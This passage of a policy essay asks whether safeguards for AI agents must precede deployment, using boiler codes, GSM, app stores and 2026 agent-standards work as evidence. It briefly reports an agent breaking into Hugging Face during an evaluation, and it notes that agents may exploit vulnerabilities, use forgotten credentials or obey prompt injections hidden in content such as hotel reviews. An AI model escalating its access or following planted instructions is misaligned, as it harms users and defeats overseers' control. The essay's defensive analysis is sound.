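On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The four-storey wooden building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 150. Massachusetts passed a boiler safety law in 1907. ASME began work on a national code in 1911 and published it in 1915. The code gave manufacturers common rules for designing and building boilers, and states could write it into law.

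Insurers had been inspecting American boilers for almost 40 years before the Grover disaster, so ignorance can't fully explain the delay in legislation. ASME says most explosions had only local consequences and attracted little national attention. It may have taken an unusually deadly one to persuade legislators to require all owners to take the precautions that careful owners already took.

Rules and inspections also had limits. In December 1910 a boiler at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, exploded and killed 17 people. An inspector had examined it that spring and approved it for use up to a fixed pressure, but a faulty gauge let the pressure rise too high.

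Measuring how many lives the code saved is difficult because it would require consistent records of deaths and of boilers in use, from before and after 1915. Modern death counts are much lower. ACHR News' *Report Cites Causes of Boiler Accidents* gives nine deaths in 1998 and 21 in 1999, including deaths from other pressure vessels. The Grover explosion alone killed almost twice as many people as died in those two years combined.

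The number of accidents can't be compared in the same way. The same report counts 2,011 incidents in 1998, against 159 explosions in 1880, but the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which collects the figures, includes failures far less serious than an explosion. The code can't account for the whole fall in deaths either, since steel and automatic controls improved and factories replaced steam engines with electric motors.

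Boilers are the strongest of these cases for the harm claim because nobody could reverse the Grover explosion, whereas phone companies could cancel a fraudulent bill. Even so, the history doesn't show that Americans should have done without steam power until 1915. Compulsory inspection in 1880 would have demanded much less, and boiler inspectors were already in business.

### Learning from an earlier generation

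GSM and the App Store suggest that safeguards present at launch usually come from the failures of earlier technology. Apple could learn from Symbian, on which security companies were detecting several hundred viruses and worms a year by 2007. GSM's European engineers could learn from their own analogue networks, which *Foreword to the First Edition*, from a book on mobile security, describes as having "a total absence of adequate security features".

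But GSM's designers agreed on its basic features in 1987 and launched it in 1992, several years before American losses from phone cloning peaked. They needed an earlier system whose weaknesses they could study, but those weaknesses were visible before criminals had fully exploited them.

Inherited safeguards tend to protect against the previous problem. RCR Wireless' *Fraud more difficult to detect as industry advances* gives the example of Southwestco, an American phone company that introduced prepaid phones when the industry was worried about cloning. The company did not anticipate that criminals would use the prepaid service for fraud. GSM's designers similarly concentrated on fake phones and did not protect against fake base stations.

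New systems also repeat old mistakes. Analogue cordless phones had been easy to impersonate, so the digital cordless standard allowed for challenge-response authentication, but in 2001 Anderson found that manufacturers didn't seem to be using it. *WiFi versus 1st Generation Cellular*, a presentation, compares early Wi-Fi's security failures with those of analogue phones. Wi-Fi's designers could have drawn on the phone industry's experience. More recently, ClawHub let almost anyone publish skills without review, more than 17 years after Google had tried something similar with Android apps.

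| Technology | Earlier failure | Safeguard in the design | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | Cloned analogue phones | Secret key in the SIM | Fake base stations |
| App Store | Viruses on earlier smartphones | Review and code signing | Abuse of certificates that bypassed review |
| Digital cordless phones | Calls stolen through analogue cordless phones | Optional authentication | Early phones apparently didn't use it |

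Knowing about a threat therefore does not guarantee safeguards at launch. GSM's operators lost money to cloning, and because they were replacing the whole system anyway, they could require a SIM in every phone. Apple controlled the phone, the store and the signing keys. A cordless phone maker, by contrast, could save money by leaving out authentication, and the customer would pay for the stolen calls.

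The failure of the online payment standard SET shows a different limit on designing safeguards in advance. Designers can probably predict an attack more easily than they can predict how much inconvenience people will accept to prevent it.

### The technologies missing from history

Phones, app stores and steam power all succeeded, so they are a poor test of the adoption claim. A technology that people abandoned because they didn't trust it may leave little record, and anyone who remembers it may blame its price or poor design instead.

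Studying only successful technologies can hide the value of safeguards. Suppose companies launch 50 technologies with good safeguards and 200 without them, and half of the first group succeed but only a fifth of the second. A historian who studies only the successes will find 25 with early safeguards and 40 without. Most successful technologies will seem to have done fine without safeguards, even though having them made success two and a half times as likely.

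The bias can also run the other way. Writers are more likely to remember the Grover factory, where 58 people died, than the boilers that ran for 30 years without trouble, so it can seem that launching without safeguards usually ends badly. Safeguards that work are also easy to overlook, because writers rarely mention the explosions that inspectors prevented. GSM was unusual because analogue networks were still running beside it, so people could see what it was preventing.

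The drawbacks of safeguards are often invisible too. Apple can count the apps it rejects, but not those that developers never wrote because they expected rejection.

A fairer study would choose its cases before looking at how they turned out. For example, a researcher could list every mobile app store that opened between 2008 and 2012, including those that closed, record what each checked at launch, and then compare their growth and malware. The researcher would have to account for funding, since stores with more money might have both better checks and more customers. The same method would work for agents if someone started now, recording the safeguards of every new skill registry and agent marketplace before anyone knows which will survive.

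## How fast agent standards are catching up, and whether agents differ from earlier technologies

Two years after MCP's release, payment companies have working schemes for agents' purchases, but most shared standards for agents' identity and authority are still drafts. How much that delay matters depends on whether safeguards will be easier to add to agents than they were to email or routing, and whether agents can do damage faster than earlier software could.

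### What existed in late 2026

| Work | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Encourage industry standards for agents | Consultations and early guidance |
| IETF work on agent communication | Let agents from different organisations work on a shared task | Participants backed a working group in July but rejected its proposed scope |
| IETF's Web Bot Auth group | Let websites verify automated visitors | In development, though ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests |
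| Authorization proposals | Pass limited authority to agents | Competing drafts |
| FIDO's credentials for agents | Tie an agent's authority to its user's consent | Early development |
| Mastercard's and Google's payment schemes | Record what a customer approved | Published, with some real purchases |
| US-China work on trade and finance | Make agents trustworthy across borders | Agreement mentioned by Pentland, without a date or terms |

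NIST announced its initiative on 17 February 2026 (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). That was almost 15 months after MCP's release. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page, the agency will host technical meetings and look for gaps, while industry leads on the standards themselves.

The same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies basic questions, including how AI agents differ from other software agents. Comments were due by 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and by then OpenClaw had already been through its first wave of malicious skills.

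NIST has since published advice. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which apply to ordinary software as well as agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. But Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the identity project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. This is a large gap, because the project could help an airline manage its own refund agent but not decide whether to trust a stranger's agent.

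The IETF started earlier. In May 2025, *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) set out what agents would need from new protocols. It was an Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires after six months. The IETF reported that about 125 people attended a side meeting in Montreal that November and roughly as many joined online. According to the Internet Society, a session in March 2026 was meant only to coordinate the various efforts. The request for a meeting on whether to form a working group came in May (Krishnan, 2026, *Agent Communication Protocols*), and the meeting took place on 23 July.

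Draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record a non-binding show of hands in which participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51, but voted 124 to 38 that its initial scope was wrong. Of those taking part, 137 offered to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they were willing to implement the protocols, which is a weak start for an organisation that values running code.

The proposed layer would track a task as it passed between agents. For example, it might let a traveller cancel a hotel but keep the flight when several companies' agents had arranged the trip. One participant pointed out that the next version of MCP, due five days later, would remove sessions. The proposal's supporters replied that they meant a different kind of session. Another participant asked why developers who already used MCP and A2A at scale would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer.

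Stephen Farrell raised a more serious problem. The authorization information that agents would pass along is very complicated, and nobody had a proof of concept for handling it safely. He suggested waiting until others had built one, which is the argument for learning from use, here made within a standards body.

The proposal also left identity to other IETF groups. A participant objected that those groups' credentials identify running programs and eventually expire, but an audit needs to find the person or company responsible long afterwards. An IETF agenda lists a separate exploratory session on auditing at the November meeting.

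Several groups are working separately on authorization for agents. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is feeding into work at the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. An IETF group is working on a third approach. Flanagan hoped to finish a guide to these efforts "before another dozen drafts appear". A developer who picks one now may have to switch later.

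Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C, which develops web standards, than people might expect. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group has the narrow job of letting websites check cryptographically which automated program is visiting. ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests by the end of 2025, so in this case deployment and standardisation are happening together.

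FIDO's work on consent is less advanced. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) names FIDO among the organisations working on trust and approval for agents, along with GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers. These identifiers could help with identity binding because they already refer to legal entities.

The payment companies have got furthest. Writing for the World Economic Forum in September, Shikiar reported that Mastercard's Agent Pay already supported purchases in travel and retail, and that Visa's data showed agent transactions moving from pilots to real deployment within a year. Both claims rely on the companies' own accounts, and agents' share of Black Friday spending was still small. But merchants need access to payment networks and have to follow their rules, which gives the networks an advantage over the IETF.

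The US-China work is the hardest to assess. In July Pentland called the agreement "recent" and said its aim was an interoperable architecture for agents in trade and finance, but an official text would be needed to tell whether it commits either government to anything. Pentland thinks the technical path is reasonably clear because these fields have centuries of shared practice. A bank and an exporter, for example, already agree on what counts as payment, though their agents don't yet have a common way to prove that it was made. This shared practice is a fair reason to expect that some safeguards can be designed in advance.

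### Agents that act faster than people can respond

Shikiar argues that risk "compounds faster this time" because agents can complete transactions with much less human involvement than earlier online shopping required. For example, a faulty agent that ordered a $200 item every minute while its owner slept would place 480 orders and spend $96,000 in eight hours. A person making the same mistake on a website would probably notice after one or two orders.

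Asking the owner to approve each order would produce 480 requests. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals with a stolen password send the victim login prompts until the victim approves one without thinking. It mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a whole course of action at the start, as a possible remedy. A spending cap is simpler. A limit of $1,000 a day would stop the faulty agent after five orders.

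Speed alone doesn't set agents apart from earlier technologies, since the Morris worm also spread quickly in 1988. But the worm could use only the few attacks Morris had written into it, while an agent can look for new ones. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. An agent broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, so this risk is not just theoretical.

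This difference matters mainly for judging the harm of deploying early. There is strong evidence that agents can act too quickly for people to supervise, including the theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours. That evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that the whole trust infrastructure must come first. Automated checks work at the same speed as agents, and those that Nguyen and Husain tested added almost no delay. A company can also introduce caps and narrow permissions by itself. Speed is therefore a strong reason to have caps and narrow permissions from the first day, but a weaker reason to wait for a global registry.

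### Capabilities that outrun the standards process

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

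The IETF's last four main meetings were about four months apart, long enough at METR's rate for a typical time horizon to double between meetings. The July meeting came more than 14 months after Rosenberg and Jennings's draft. If that rate had held throughout, time horizons would have doubled four times, a sixteenfold increase, before participants had agreed on a scope.

How much this matters depends on the safeguard. A car's number plate works just as well if the car gets a faster engine, and a cryptographic signature or a spending cap remains useful when an agent can work for longer. Other safeguards rest on assumptions about what agents can do. Requiring a person to review each step is manageable when an agent works for ten minutes, but not when it works for a day. Similarly, a sandbox that contains current agents may not contain more capable ones.

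METR's figures are strong evidence that agents are improving quickly at software work, but we can infer little from them about how fast standards go out of date, because nobody has measured that directly. The figures also don't clearly favour building trust infrastructure before large-scale deployment. At METR's rate, agents' time horizons would grow about tenfold during a one-year wait. Designers could test their safeguards on unreleased models, but they would have no record of how the public used those models. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to keep safeguards designed in advance simple and independent of an agent's abilities.

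### Reusing OAuth

The engineers who secured web connections and domain names had to develop new systems and then persuade people to install them. Agents can use much of what already exists. In its August post, NIST lists several standards and proposals that could fix the bad habits of early deployments:

- SPIFFE gives each running program its own identity, so a company can tell its agents apart.
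- DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who steals only the token can't use it.
- Rich Authorization Requests let an app ask for something specific, such as one flight to New York for under $400, where an ordinary token might cover all bookings.
- Transaction Tokens, still in development, would carry the limits on a task from one agent to the next.

Rosenberg and Jennings described how a traveller could use ordinary OAuth to authorise an agent to use their United and Delta accounts. The agent compares the fares and books the better one. Neither airline needs a contract with the agent's maker.

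Eighteen months later, United announced its ban on unauthorised agents. OAuth had existed all along, so the lack of a protocol can't fully explain the ban. United might also have worried about things OAuth doesn't cover, such as who pays for a mistake.

Engineers also disagree about how well OAuth can serve agents. NIST thinks companies can handle many cases with existing methods, but the minutes of the July IETF meeting include a comment that OAuth had been found not to fit. These views are compatible if NIST means a company's own agents and the critic meant chains of agents belonging to different organisations. Brian Carpenter, who asked in 1989 whether OSI was too late, commented at the July meeting that crossing trust boundaries makes everything harder.

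An OpenID Foundation (2026) group told NIST that people and agents expect detailed answers from an identity layer that is "still maturing". Zhou and colleagues' tests of MCP servers suggest that reuse can also spread old mistakes.

The possibility of reusing these standards is good evidence that safeguards can be added later for agents inside one organisation, which can adopt the standards without waiting for anyone else. It is weak evidence for agents from outside the organisation, because the hardest parts of the standards are still drafts and an old standard doesn't give an airline, for example, a new reason to accept them.

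### Central updates and three model families

Android phones went unpatched partly because each fix had to pass through several companies. A company that hosts its own agent avoids this problem. If OpenAI changes how ChatGPT Agent handles payments, every customer can get the change the same day without installing anything.

NIST expects people to keep running their own agents even if cloud services offer better security. It warns that these local agents often act through their user's own account, keep long-lived credentials in local files, and make it hard to maintain a central list of agents. OpenClaw users get version 2.0's safeguards only if they install it.

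Most of the leading agents in the AI Agent Index also rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The three companies that develop these models could therefore make most of the agents more resistant to prompt injection by improving the models. Nothing similar was possible for email in 2006, when many companies and universities ran their own servers.

But agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses, so a prompt injection that works on one shopping agent may work on others, much as one bad certification authority endangered every website. Users can also switch to models with downloadable weights, which their developers can't update remotely.

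Control over models doesn't automatically give these companies control over trust infrastructure either. OpenClaw sends a request to an airline from software on the user's computer, so the company that supplies the model can't sign it. The company could require agents that use its model to sign their requests, much as Chrome pressed sites to adopt HTTPS, but it might lose customers to a rival with looser rules.

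Both differences give reason to expect retrofits to go better for agents than they did for routing. The evidence is fairly strong for changes one company can make to its own product. For shared systems, the expectation rests mostly on how few companies there are. Those companies could enforce an identity standard, but whether they would is largely untested.

### AI that repairs software

Formal verification could reduce attackers' advantage in Ross Anderson's calculation about software bugs. It uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a property for every input the proof covers, so it can rule out a whole class of bugs. It used to be far too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

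Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but this doesn't mean that every program built with the library is secure.

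How much such proofs would help agent standards depends on the kind of flaw. A proof could have caught the mistake in MCP servers that failed to check return addresses properly. But the most common flaw Zhou and colleagues found was that servers let anyone register with any return address. Many of those servers may have been working as their developers intended, and a proof that a program follows its design doesn't help if the design is unsafe. Such a proof also doesn't stop an agent from following malicious instructions in a hotel review.

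Cheaper repairs could still give companies a good reason to fix problems for their customers that they would otherwise leave alone. In the earlier example, companies that bore only a quarter of the losses needed 30 months to recover the cost of a retrofit. If AI cut that cost by nine-tenths, they would need only three.

But labour is only one obstacle. A network that rejects suspicious routes can lose traffic, however easy the software is to install. An owner who has forgotten about a server won't ask an AI to repair it, while attackers can use AI to find it. Easier repair might therefore widen the gap between well-maintained systems and neglected ones.

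There is strong evidence that AI can now repair and check code at scale. More than any other difference from earlier technologies, this could make the history of slow retrofits a misleading guide to whether safeguards can be added later. But there is much less evidence that the people responsible for insecure systems will use AI this way.

AI may also speed up some of the work of writing standards. For example, a co-chair of the July IETF meeting used an AI agent to compile the minutes. But companies with different interests will probably still need several meetings to agree on a scope.
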